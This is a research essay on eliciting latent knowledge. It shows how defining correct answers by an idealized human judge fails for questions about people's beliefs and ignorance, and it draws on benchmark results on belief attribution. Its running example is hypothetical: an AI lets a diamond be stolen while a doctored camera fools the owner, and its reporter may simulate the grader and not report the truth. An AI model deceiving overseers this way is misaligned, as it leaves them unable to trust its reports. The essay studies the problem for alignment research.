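# Questions whose correct answer changes when the human judge is idealized

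## The idealized judge as a standard of correct answers, and how it can fail

An AI system may know things that the people questioning it cannot check, which makes it hard to say what a correct answer from it would be. One proposed standard is that the correct answer is the one an idealized judge would give. This judge is the human questioner as they would be after learning everything relevant that the AI knows, including the concepts it uses. The standard seems right for many questions about the physical world, but it fails when the learning would change what the question is about. Philosophers have found this kind of mistake before in definitions of truth and of knowledge.

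### A camera, a diamond and two reporters

The usual illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. It describes an imaginary vault full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI does it. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video that the camera will show afterwards. A search then picks the actions whose predicted video people would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. Suppose that one of them ends with a thief taking the diamond and the camera showing a picture of it. The owner sees a diamond on the video and is content, but the predictor could hardly have predicted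 that video without computing somewhere that the camera would stop showing the room as it is.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its trainers cannot check. ARC's basic set-up adds a reporter to the predictor, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions in words. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough to label with confidence, and hope it will keep answering honestly about scenes they do not understand.

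The difficulty is that the owner and the AI's predictor may represent the world in different ontologies, or sets of concepts and variables. The owner thinks about where the diamond is, with possible values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor may have no such variable and might instead track every point in space and what occupies it. Given this ontology mismatch, one kind of reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into the owner's terms. Another kind, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. When asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

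Christiano and colleagues could not tell which of the two training would produce, since both score equally well on every scene that people label correctly. Where a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training may produce an agent that simulates the grader even when the graders never err during training, if they would err in some situation outside it and the training method does not favour any optimal agent over the others. If the graders make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, then under the theorem's assumptions every optimal agent is a simulator.

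A natural response is to improve the human. ARC tried this in stages. The person who labels the scene could be the one who operated the vault, and who therefore knows what the trick was. People could be given AI assistants that speed up ordinary science. Or one could search directly for the change in a person's picture of the world that would make their predictions best, a proposal called imitative generalization. ARC found a way for each to fail. Imitative generalization fails because the best picture might contain no diamonds, only variables nobody has a word for, and a person who adopted it would not know how to label anything except the video itself.

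Still, Christiano and colleagues saw some hope here. They compared the situation to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Working out that code from scratch might take civilization tens of thousands of years. But people who were given the code could watch it run, and once they found the right match between its parts and ordinary objects, the match might be obvious. Christiano and colleagues wanted to convince themselves that a team of humans could do this with enough time, though they did not expect anyone to have that much time.

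If a human who had absorbed the AI's whole picture of the world would recognize which parts of it amount to a diamond, we can define the correct answer as whatever that human would say. This definition doesn't require anyone to translate between the two ontologies in advance. It also gives the right answer in the vault case, since a judge who knows about the doctored camera will say that the diamond is gone. ARC did not base its own work on such a definition. It admitted that it had no formal account of what a model knows, and it relied on human judgement to decide particular cases.

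### What ARC's restrictions exclude

ARC also confined itself to what it called narrow questions. These already mean something to the person asking, and their right answer would be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". When ARC looked for counterexamples to a training method, it wanted questions about something "out there", with effects that the person roughly understands, such as whether the diamond is in the room, but not whether the AI is lying.

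Some of the problems an idealized judge would face disappear at this point. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that knows about viruses and a population that blames the flu on miasma, or bad air. If ten people fell ill at a party and someone asks whether there was miasma there, a person who had learned virology would probably no longer use the word, and it is unclear what answer that leaves for the people who still do. ARC set such cases aside as more philosophy than machine learning. ARC reasoned that narrow answers might be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

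But the restriction on vagueness and unfamiliar concepts still allows questions about people. It has to, given what ARC wanted the answers for. The ARC report notes that a reassuring video of contented humans might actually show, for example, actors trained to look happy or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. An overseer would need to ask about such possibilities, and some questions about people will be about what they know.

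If nobody has tried to learn the AI's ontology, the true answer to "Has any human learned the AI's ontology?" is no. The question is about the human population, and an observer who understood what was happening would find it unambiguous. But the idealized judge is a human who has learned the AI's ontology, so that judge would answer yes. An AI trained to give the judge's answer would therefore mislead its overseers about something important, telling them that someone understands how it represents the world when no one does.

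### The conditional fallacy

Defining correct answers by an idealized judge is an example of what philosophers call a response-dependent definition. Such definitions explain a property, or truth itself, by how certain judges would respond under certain conditions. On one familiar account, being red means looking red to normal viewers in daylight. A view usually attributed to C. S. Peirce, perhaps unfairly, holds that a statement is true if investigators would believe it at the ideal limit of inquiry.

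Definitions that appeal to an idealized judge invite a mistake that Robert Shope, in a 1978 paper, named the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to define a fact by what would hold under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact. One of Shope's targets was Roderick Firth's theory of ethics, on which an act is right if an ideal observer, fully informed and impartial, would approve of it. Suppose that people ought to decide serious trials by jury because no single person is well enough informed and impartial to decide them alone. An ideal observer among them would be able to decide alone, and might well see no point in juries. The definition then makes juries wrong for a world that has no ideal observer and needs them.

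Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, give another case, from Shope's later work on knowledge. One theory holds that a justified belief counts as knowledge if it has no defeaters. A truth is a defeater if you would lose your justification for the original belief if you were justified in believing that truth. Suppose it is raining in Lima and Ann has no opinion about whether it is. She can surely know that she has no opinion. But if she were justified in believing that it is raining there, she would no longer be justified in thinking that she has no opinion. The rain in Lima is therefore a defeater, and the theory implies that Ann cannot know she has no opinion.

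The question about the AI's ontology has a closer ancestor, in Alvin Plantinga's *How to Be an Anti-Realist* (1982). Plantinga was attacking the view that truth is what ideally rational people would believe in ideal circumstances. His argument, which he credited to an idea of Ernest Sosa's, needs very little logic, and Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, puts it in a general form that fits the idealized judge as it stands. Let Q be the statement that some human has learned everything relevant that the AI knows. The standard is then an equivalence, and because it is a definition it should hold necessarily:

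*p is true if and only if, were Q the case, the judge would assert p.*

Now put Q itself in the place of p.

1. Suppose that Q could hold without the judge's asserting Q. In that situation Q would be true, while the right-hand side would be false, because its condition would hold and its result would not. That breaks the equivalence.
2. So, necessarily, if Q holds then the judge asserts Q.
3. If that link is necessary, it would hold in particular were Q to come about. Hence, were Q the case, the judge would assert Q.
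4. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, with Q for p. So Q is true.

From the definition alone, we would have to conclude that some human has learned what the AI knows. Plantinga added one more principle of modal logic, that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, and derived that ideal circumstances hold in every possible world. He concluded that the only sensible way to hold this view of truth is to believe in God. Brogaard and Salerno rebuilt the proof line by line and found that its result came from Shope's fallacy again, not from anything especially theological.

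This problem does not depend on the judge being careless or short of information, as Wright shows with an omniscient being. Suppose we accept the harmless-sounding principle that a statement is true if and only if an omniscient being would believe it if one existed. The same four steps then prove that an omniscient being exists. Omniscience instead implies that such a being would believe whatever *would be* true if it existed.

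According to Wright, a plain statement can be conceptually equivalent to a claim about what some indicator of its truth would show under conditions C only if it is certain in advance that C would not change whether the statement is true. For example, the statement "No human has learned the AI's ontology" is true. If the equivalence holds, a judge who has learned the ontology must assert that nobody has, which is false in her world. If she instead answers correctly about her own world, the standard gives the wrong answer about ours.

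A defender of the standard might appeal to the word "relevant". Hilary Putnam, whose view of truth was one of those under attack, protested that he had never meant a single set of conditions ideal for every question. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, it is enough to be in the study with good light, working eyes and a clear head. Similarly, someone who hasn't learned the AI's ontology could survey people to find out whether anyone has, and correctly report that nobody has.

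That rescues the example, but I doubt it rescues much else.

Suppose the AI itself swapped the diamond, so no human knows it is gone, and the owner asks, "Has the diamond gone without any human knowing it?" The true answer is yes. But a human who had learned enough to say yes would know that the diamond was gone, which would make the answer no. Teaching the judge less does not help, because the judge cannot reach the right answer without learning that the diamond is gone. This question is also close to the first one a vault owner would want to ask.

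Brogaard and Salerno also argue, more abstractly, against giving each question its own ideal conditions. They use the statement "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true", which is true whenever the conditions ideal for judging it hold. Plantinga's steps then still lead to the conclusion that, necessarily, at least one thinker exists.

Wright's own repair puts the condition first: if a suitably placed judge were to consider p, then p would be true if and only if the judge believed it. This avoids the fallacy because it compares the judge's belief with the facts of the judge's own world. For the same reason, it implies nothing about a world without such a judge, which is the world where somebody has to grade the AI's answer. A grader would want the idealized judge to answer about the actual person and situation, not the situation in which the judge exists. This report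 calls that rule the split standard.

The standard also runs into trouble if no human could possibly learn what the AI knows. The philosopher David Lewis favoured a reading of conditionals on which "if Q were the case, the judge would assert p" is automatically true when Q is impossible. "The diamond is there" and "the diamond has gone" would then both be correct. If these conditionals are automatically false instead, neither answer is correct. But having too small a brain probably doesn't make the learning impossible in the strict sense that matters here, so this problem may not seriously threaten the standard.

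### Questions as variables in a causal graph

One can also define a correct answer with no judge in the definition at all. Friedl and colleagues draw the AI's environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the AI's decision, here its answer, and another for the reward it receives in training. In their running example an AI reads a weather report with figures for temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine is a node with arrows into the measurements, though neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. A question is the name of a node, and an answer is a value for it. Two definitions follow:

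- An answer y to a question about Y is *truthful* if and only if Y = y in the environment as it really is.
- An answer y is *honest* if and only if y is the most probable value of Y by the AI's own model, given what the AI observes. In symbols, Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′, with the probabilities taken from the AI's model.

Honest answers and truthful answers can differ. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time is honest but not truthful when passing on one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to identify the true value.

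Under these definitions, the truthful answer to "Has any human learned the AI's ontology?" is "no", because the question refers to a variable whose value is "no". The answer doesn't depend on what anyone would say after an education that never took place.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share the same set of variables, and that every question unambiguously picks out one of them. They list this among their limitations, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model of the world. But the idealized judge was introduced to deal with ontology mismatch, where the human and the AI don't share the same variables. The graph gives the right answer only where someone has already solved the problem of translating between them, so it can be used to detect a judge's mistakes but not to replace the judge.

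The graph can also be used to sort questions by whether the AI's answer can affect the variables they ask about. If no path of arrows leads from the answer to a variable, the answer cannot affect it, and the variable's probabilities are the same whatever policy the AI follows. For example, if the owner asks at 12:01 whether the diamond was in the vault at noon, the AI's answer cannot change whether it was. Other variables are downstream of the answer. If depositors read the AI's forecast of whether a bank will fail next week and act on it, the chance of failure may depend on the chance the AI announces.

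The definition of honesty is circular for facts that the answer helps to cause. It calls for the probability of Y given what the AI observes before answering. When the answer affects Y, this probability is undefined until we fix how the AI will answer, but the definition uses the probability to determine the answer. The theorem about honest and truthful answers does not cover these cases either, because it applies to what Friedl and colleagues call unmediated tasks, in which the answer has no influence on the environment that feeds back into the reward. Forecasting is not such a task when the forecast is rewarded for matching an event it helped to bring about.

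A question's timing can determine whether the AI's answer can affect the fact being asked about. If the AI answers on Monday afternoon, whether any human had learned its ontology by Monday morning is already settled. Whether any human ever will learn it is not settled, since a discouraging answer might stop people from trying or provoke someone into it. The idealized judge still gets the question about Monday morning wrong, because the idealization supposes learning that never happens. In the bank example, by contrast, the fact changes because the AI actually gives an answer and people read it.

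## Do I believe the diamond is safe? A question about one's own belief

Suppose the vault's owner has watched the video and is 95 per cent confident that the diamond is safe. The AI knows the camera was doctored and puts the chance at 2 per cent. If the owner asks, "Do I believe the diamond is safe?", the true answer is yes. But the idealized judge is the owner after learning what the AI knows, so she also puts the chance at 2 per cent and, answering about her own belief, says no.

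Philosophers disagree about how confident people have to be before they count as believing something. Some think believing something means taking it for granted, which a person who is 95 per cent sure may not do. But the example works for any cut-off between 2 and 95 per cent. It needs no cut-off if the owner asks, "How confident am I that the diamond is safe?", because the right answer is then 95 per cent and the judge says 2 per cent.

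If the owner's probability that the diamond is safe is h and the AI's is a, the judge reports a when the truth is h. Her error is |h − a|, which is also how much the AI's information would change the owner's probability. The standard therefore gets the owner's confidence right only when that information would not change it, and does worst when the owner is most badly misled. Suppose the owner asks the AI to keep a diary of her beliefs, perhaps to show an insurer later that she acted in good faith. If the AI gave the judge's answers, the diary would wrongly record that she had doubted the diamond's safety from the moment it disappeared.

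### Finding out what you believe by looking at the world

The judge answers as people ordinarily do, according to an observation by the philosopher Gareth Evans in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), so she is not being careless. Gertler (2011) quotes his example in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*. To answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, Evans would have to consider the same things as he would to answer whether there will be one. Presumably he would think about armies and treaties, not about himself. To find out whether he believes p, he uses "whatever procedure I have for answering the question whether p".

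This usually works well, because people consult the same evidence that gave them the belief. The judge follows the same procedure with different evidence. She asks herself whether the diamond is safe, sees that it almost certainly isn't, and reports that she doesn't believe it is. Her report is true of her, but the question was about an owner who has only seen the video.

Gertler argues that the procedure can go wrong even for ordinary people. Alex Byrne, another philosopher, had turned Evans's remark into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Suppose someone with no opinion about the weather hears the question "Do you believe that it is raining?" They look out of the window, see rain and say yes. They formed that belief only after hearing the question. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. She says that to learn what you already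 believed, you have to use only the evidence you had when you heard the question.

One of her analogies fits the idealized judge especially well. You are in a restaurant facing a mirrored wall, and your companion asks whether you can see in the mirror who is sitting behind you. Idealizing the judge is like turning round, which would give you a much better view of the person but stop you from answering the question.

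### What the two reporters would answer

In the original vault problem, the human simulator was the reporter to worry about because it repeats the owner's mistake about the diamond. But the owner is not mistaken about her own belief. When she asks "Do I believe the diamond is safe?", the human simulator predicts what a person who had seen the video would say, and so correctly answers yes.

This question is harder for the direct translator than the one about the diamond, which it could find by its position. The owner's belief is also a fact about the world, but the translator would have to find it in the AI's model of the owner, and the AI may not have one. The predictor only has to forecast video. In the set-up that Christiano and colleagues describe, a separate model learns how people will rate the video. If the AI represents the owner's state of mind anywhere, it might be in that second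 model, where a reporter attached to the predictor would not find it.

A language model is more likely to represent what people believe, because it learns from a great deal of writing about them. Even then, it may not store the belief separately from reality. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that a character's belief and reality share a slot in the model, which distinguishes them by how it routes information through that slot. If that is typical, a translator that read only the slot could confuse the belief with reality.

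Suppose the diamond has in fact gone, and the owner asks about both the diamond and her belief.

| | Is the diamond safe? | Do I believe it is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | Yes |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Idealized judge, speaking for herself | No | No |
| Direct translator that finds the owner's belief | No | Yes |

The simulator gives the same answer to both questions, and so does the judge. Evans's observation would lead us to expect this, since each answers as a single person looking at the world would. We could therefore check a reporter whose inner workings nobody understands by asking it both questions about many scenes and looking for any where its answers differ. A difference would be some evidence that the reporter isn't just simulating the owner, though it could also be an error. Answers that never differed would be suspicious only if the owner is sometimes wrong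 about the diamond.

The human simulator can also get this question wrong. It has to start from what this owner has seen, so it will go wrong if, say, a guard has phoned her with bad news and it doesn't take the call into account. And it predicts what she would say, which may not be what she believes. Gertler describes a man, Nick, who grew up thinking that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows the evidence is against it, and would say he doesn't believe it. But whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and has to drop a few grains over his shoulder. Gertler thinks Nick still believes the superstition. If she is right, a human simulator would be wrong about Nick, while a translator with a good model of his behaviour could be right.

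### Four questions with similar wording

"Do I believe the diamond is safe?" can be a request for several different facts. García Rodríguez, in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, points out that "Do you believe that p?" may ask what someone already thinks, or may invite them to make up their mind. When an AI knows more than the person asking, it helps to separate four questions:

| Question | True answer | Idealized judge's answer |
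|---|---|---|
| What do I believe now, as I ask? | 95% | 2% |
| What did I believe before you answered? | 95% | 95%, if she remembers correctly |
| What does the evidence support? | 2% on all the AI's evidence, perhaps 95% on the video alone | 2% |
| What would I believe if you told me? | 2% if I learned all that you know, perhaps 68% if I heard only your verdict | 2% |

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, explain why the tense matters. If someone asks whether you intend to vote, you can decide on the spot to vote and truthfully say yes, but that doesn't tell you whether you *already* intended to. Similarly, you can settle what you now believe by reasoning about the matter. To find out what you already believed, you can ask yourself the question and notice your first response, without reasoning about it, because reasoning might change the belief you are trying to detect.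 The judge has already done as much reasoning about the diamond as anyone could.

Putting the question in the past tense helps her. If the owner learned everything the AI knows, she would learn it after watching the video, so it would still be true that she had been 95 per cent confident beforehand. The judge can report this from memory, but people's memory of their earlier judgements is biased. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* describes a standard experiment in which people estimate something unfamiliar, such as how many muscles humans use for talking, then see the correct figure and try to recall their estimate. Their recollections tend to drift towards the correct figure, even when the experimenters ask them to ignore it. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found a similar drift in remembered confidence. In an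 experiment with about 400 people, participants' memory of how confident they had been before a task moved towards how well they then did. The effect was modest, and a judge who also had the AI's records could look up her earlier confidence.

The idealized judge is best suited to the question about evidence, provided that "the evidence" means all of it. The owner can't use the judge's 2 per cent to check whether she drew a sensible conclusion from the video, because she may have reasoned well and still been deceived.

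The judge is the owner after learning all that the AI knows. Her answer to "What would I believe if you told me?" is therefore right about an owner who learns all of that, but it can be badly wrong about one who hears only the AI's verdict. Suppose the owner starts out 95 per cent confident that the diamond is safe, which is odds of 19 to 1. She thinks the AI would report a theft 90 per cent of the time if there had been one, and 10 per cent of the time if there hadn't. A report of theft is then nine times likelier if the diamond has gone, so her odds fall to 19 to 9, or about 68 per cent, and she would still think the diamond was probably safe. To fall to 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, she would have to think the report 931 times likelier if the diamond had gone.

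### Testing language models on users' beliefs

People already ask language models such questions, and models have often made the same mistake as the idealized judge. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) examined how models handle the difference between fact, belief and knowledge. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the team's results for 24 models in November 2025. Their benchmark, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half are true, and the team made the other half false by changing details. The benchmark uses these sentences in 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions.

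In the task closest to the vault case, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the model answers yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 98.2 per cent of these questions right when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek's R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

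Models did much better when the belief was someone else's. The newer models in the study were right 95 per cent of the time on average about false beliefs that the question attributed to a "James" or a "Mary", against 62.6 per cent for the user's own false beliefs. Newer models also improved on older ones much more for other people's beliefs than for the user's. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the publisher, models older than GPT-4o lost 15.5 per cent in accuracy on third-person beliefs, while GPT-4o and later models lost only 1.6 per cent. For first-person beliefs, the older models were 38.6 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the newer models were still 34.3 per cent less likely.

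Evans's observation may help to explain this. People settle questions about their own beliefs by checking whether the thing in question is true, which is not how they find out what Mary believes, and models learn from what people write. This is only a guess, and KaBLE doesn't test it. It would fit another result Dolan reports, in which asking "Do I *really* believe" lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent. In conversation, people often ask "Do you really believe that?" to get someone to think again, so the models may have been answering a different question. Dolan's article instead suggests that the models may be matching superficial patterns.

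Much stronger models have since replaced the ones that produced these scores. The most direct follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), put the first-person questions to ten models with public weights, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. When the questions used the word "believe", accuracy was still 28 percentage points lower on average for false claims than for true ones. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93 per cent of false beliefs, but one Qwen 3.5 model, released in 2026, confirmed only 33 per cent.

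Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading companies' closed models, and nobody seems to have repeated the first-person questions on the strongest models of late 2026. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* tested third-person beliefs more recently by rerunning FANToM, a 2023 benchmark in which people join and leave a conversation and the model has to track who knows what. Its strictest measure counts a scenario only if the model gets every question about it right. GPT-4 had scored 12.3 on this measure in 2023, and humans had scored 87.5. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 in the rerun. In one error, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man who joined late knew what the others had said before he arrived. The model had read the whole conversation and attributed its own information to him, as the idealized judge does with the vault's owner. Some of the gap between models and humans may come from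 the benchmark, because at least one of its official answers is doubtful.

### A wrong picture of the user, or a habit of correcting

A model that answers no to "Do I believe that X?" might be attributing its own opinion to the user, or it might represent the user's belief correctly but be unable to leave a mistake uncorrected. James Zou, the senior author of the KaBLE study, leans towards the first. In Stanford's interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), he imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asking what fraction he believes they use. The model explains that the idea is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to.

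But the behaviour he describes also looks like correction, and Nguyen and Salim's experiments mostly support that reading. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43 per cent consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, the models that checked it were right only 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for the rest. In one example, a user "supposes" something false about the First Crusade. Gemma 3 12B begins by stating that the question is whether the claim is true, finds two errors in it, and answers no.

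Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was to answer a question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent. Part of that gain could come from the reminder that the question was about the user's belief. But a version that mentioned the user's stated belief and allowed fact-checking raised accuracy only to 56.8 per cent, and one that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2. The Qwen model that had confirmed 33 per cent of false beliefs confirmed 96 per cent once the prompt forbade fact-checking. An instruction could hardly have that effect if the model had failed to identify what the user believed.

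Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion, meaning that the models answer whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. One of their results suggests something closer to a habit of correcting people. When the prompt was "I seriously doubt that X. Do I seriously doubt that X?", the pattern reversed, and the models did worse when X was true. If they had been answering "Is X true?", they would have said yes more often for true claims here too. Instead, they seem to have withheld a yes when the user was mistaken, either by believing a falsehood or by doubting a truth.

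The habit probably doesn't explain everything, because even with fact-checking forbidden, accuracy for the "believe" group was 80.7 per cent on false claims and 94.5 per cent on true ones. Users' stated confidence also matters. The five largest models did fairly well when users said they were 0 to 80 per cent confident, but their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 per cent when users said they were 100 per cent confident. Nobody tested the range between 80 and 100 per cent, which includes the vault owner's 95 per cent.

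Training a model to stop correcting people could cause the opposite problem, sycophancy, in which the model defers to a user's false belief about the facts. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this happens when a model gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence supports. A sycophantic AI would tell the vault's owner that the diamond is safe, while an AI with the correcting habit would tell her that she doesn't believe it is. Both confuse whether the diamond is safe with whether she believes it is, which a good reply could state separately.

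### Stating both the belief and the fact

Such a reply might read: "When you asked, you were about 95 per cent sure that the diamond was safe, which was reasonable given the video. But the camera has stopped showing the room, and I put the chance that the diamond is safe at 2 per cent." The owner can check the part about her belief herself, but she needs the AI for the part about the diamond. KaBLE's multiple-choice format doesn't allow such a reply. In ordinary use, the reply could be worth giving even though part of it tells the owner something she already knows. Zou gives the example of a tutor, who has to recognize what a student is confused about before helping.

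The owner could not give this reply about herself, for a reason that G. E. Moore noticed in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence takes this back. One can sensibly say the same thing of another person, or of oneself in the past. So the AI can tell the owner that the diamond has gone and that she doesn't believe it has, and next week the owner can say that it had gone and she hadn't believed it. Like the owner, the idealized judge can't sensibly say this about her own present beliefs, so a standard built on what she would say about them will never produce the reply that the owner needs.

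The reply also has to specify which moment it describes, because "You believe that the diamond is safe" may become false as the owner reads the rest of the message. "When you asked, you believed that the diamond was safe" stays true however she reacts.

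## Am I missing something? A question about one's own confusion

After watching the video, the vault's owner might feel uneasy and ask, "Am I missing something?" The correct answer is yes, because the camera has stopped showing the room and she doesn't know it. But the idealized judge has learned everything relevant that the AI knows, so she is missing nothing and answers no when she speaks for herself. The judge also answers no to "Am I confused about this?", however confused the owner is.

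The human simulator also gets this question wrong, although it was right about the owner's belief, because people can usually say what they believe but often can't say what they have overlooked. An owner fooled by the video would say that she isn't missing anything, so the simulator answers no. The judge also answers no, because she knows about the camera, so comparing the two answers wouldn't reveal the error. The simulator does better when the owner notices a problem. If the video shows the diamond while the scale under it reads zero, the owner would admit to being confused and the simulator would answer yes, but the judge would still answer no.

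The owner might instead ask, "What should I ask next?" A question is worth asking if some answer to it could change your mind. The owner has no reason to ask "Is there a diamond on the video?", since she can see that there is, but "Does the camera still show the room?" is worth asking because a no would lower her confidence that the diamond is safe from 95 per cent to near zero. The judge already knows the answers to both, so neither could change her mind. To rank the questions for the owner, she would have to work out what the owner knows and what the owner would learn from each answer. Even good advice might give the answer away. If the AI recommends asking about the camera only when something is wrong with it, an owner who knows this can infer the problem from the recommendation alone.

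### Telling someone what they don't know

Suppose the AI gets this right and has to tell the owner what she is missing. It could say, "The diamond is gone and you do not know it." That is true when the AI says it, but it becomes false once the owner accepts it, because she then knows that the diamond is gone.

This is similar to Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", but in the second person. The AI can sensibly assert it, and only the listener has difficulty with it. *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic* (Holliday and Icard, 2010) quotes the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who noticed the problem in 1962. He wrote that "You may come to know that what I said was true", but that saying it makes it false.

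Public announcement logic makes this precise. It is a logic of what people know and of how their knowledge changes when they hear something true. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi (2005) begin their introduction to the field with card players, who know their own cards and not each other's. The logic represents a person's uncertainty by a set of possible worlds, which are the ways things might be for all she can tell. It needs two rules:

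- A person knows a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible.
- Announcing a statement deletes every world in which it was false.

The logic assumes that the announcement is true and that everyone hears and accepts it.

Let p be "the diamond is gone" and Kp be "the owner knows that p". The AI's statement is p ∧ ¬Kp, or "the diamond is gone and the owner doesn't know it". Take a model with two worlds, Gone and Safe. Gone is the real one, but the owner can't tell which one she is in.

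1. In Gone, p is true. Kp is false, because the owner considers Safe possible and p is false there. So p ∧ ¬Kp is true in Gone.
2. In Safe, p is false, so p ∧ ¬Kp is false too.
3. The announcement therefore deletes Safe and leaves only Gone.
4. Now p is true in every world the owner considers possible, so Kp is true. That makes ¬Kp false, and p ∧ ¬Kp with it.

Adding more worlds does not change the result. The statement is true only in worlds where p is true, so announcing it deletes every world where p is false. The owner was ignorant of p only because she considered at least one of those worlds possible. In the two-world model, "The diamond is gone" would have deleted the same world, so the words "and you do not know it" add nothing to what she learns about the diamond.

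The proof depends on the owner believing what the AI tells her. If she distrusts the AI and stays 68 per cent sure that the diamond is safe, as in the earlier example, she still doesn't know that it is gone, so the AI can truthfully keep telling her that she doesn't know.

### The muddy children

People can also end their ignorance by announcing it, without mentioning the fact they don't know. The standard example is the muddy children puzzle, which the logician Johan van Benthem presents as a film in which each frame has fewer possible worlds.

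Three children have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other two's foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy", and asks whether any of them knows if she is muddy. They are honest and reason perfectly, and they all answer at the same moment. D stands for dirty and C for clean, so DDC means only the third child is clean. Before the father speaks, there are eight possible worlds.

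| Announcement | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| "At least one of you is muddy" | CCC | 7 |
| "None of us knows" | DCC, CDC, CCD | 4 |
| "None of us knows", again | DDC, DCD, CDD | 1 (DDD) |

If only one child were muddy, she would see two clean faces and know at once that the father meant her. When nobody speaks up, this rules out the worlds with one muddy child. If two were muddy, each of them would see one muddy face and one clean one. She would reason that if she were clean, the other muddy child would have known the first time. Since the other child stayed silent, she would now know that she was muddy. When nobody speaks up again, this rules out the worlds with two muddy children. Only DDD is left, so all three know they are muddy.

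The children have said the same thing twice, and none of them mentioned any mud. What they said was still true after the first time, but saying it again made it false.

The children's reasoning can't start without the father's remark, even though each child could already see two muddy faces. In the original eight worlds no child knows her own state, so "None of us knows" is true in all of them and rules none of them out. His remark makes it common knowledge that someone is muddy. Each child knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that she knows it, and so on. Before he spoke, a child could suppose that she was clean, and that the second child might then suppose the same of herself and so think that the third might see nobody muddy.

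### Which statements defeat themselves

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2006), in *The Secret of My Success*, call a statement successful if it always becomes common knowledge once someone announces it. They found that cases where this fails could describe or explain a growing number of puzzles in philosophy and in the analysis of information systems. It is hard to predict which statements will fail. For example, "The diamond is gone" is successful, and so is "You do not know that the diamond is gone", at least for a listener who is always aware of her own ignorance, but the statement that joins them with "and" is not.

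Holliday and Icard call a statement self-refuting if it always becomes false when the listener learns it, and unsuccessful if it sometimes does. "The diamond is gone, and for all you know the guard is honest" is unsuccessful but not self-refuting. It usually stays true after the diamond's owner hears it. But if she knows that an honest guard would have kept the diamond safe, she will infer that the guard is dishonest, and the second half of the sentence becomes false.

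Their main result is that, for a single introspective person, all such failures come from sentences like Moore's. A self-refuting statement, once rewritten in a standard form, always asserts some fact and that the listener lacks information about it. An unsuccessful one contains a part that behaves this way in some circumstances, as the sentence about the guard does. Some statements are certain to stay true once the listener hears them, including all those built only from plain facts and their denials, using "and", "or" and "you know that". An AI that never mentioned what its listener *doesn't* know would avoid this problem, but it couldn't answer the owner's question.

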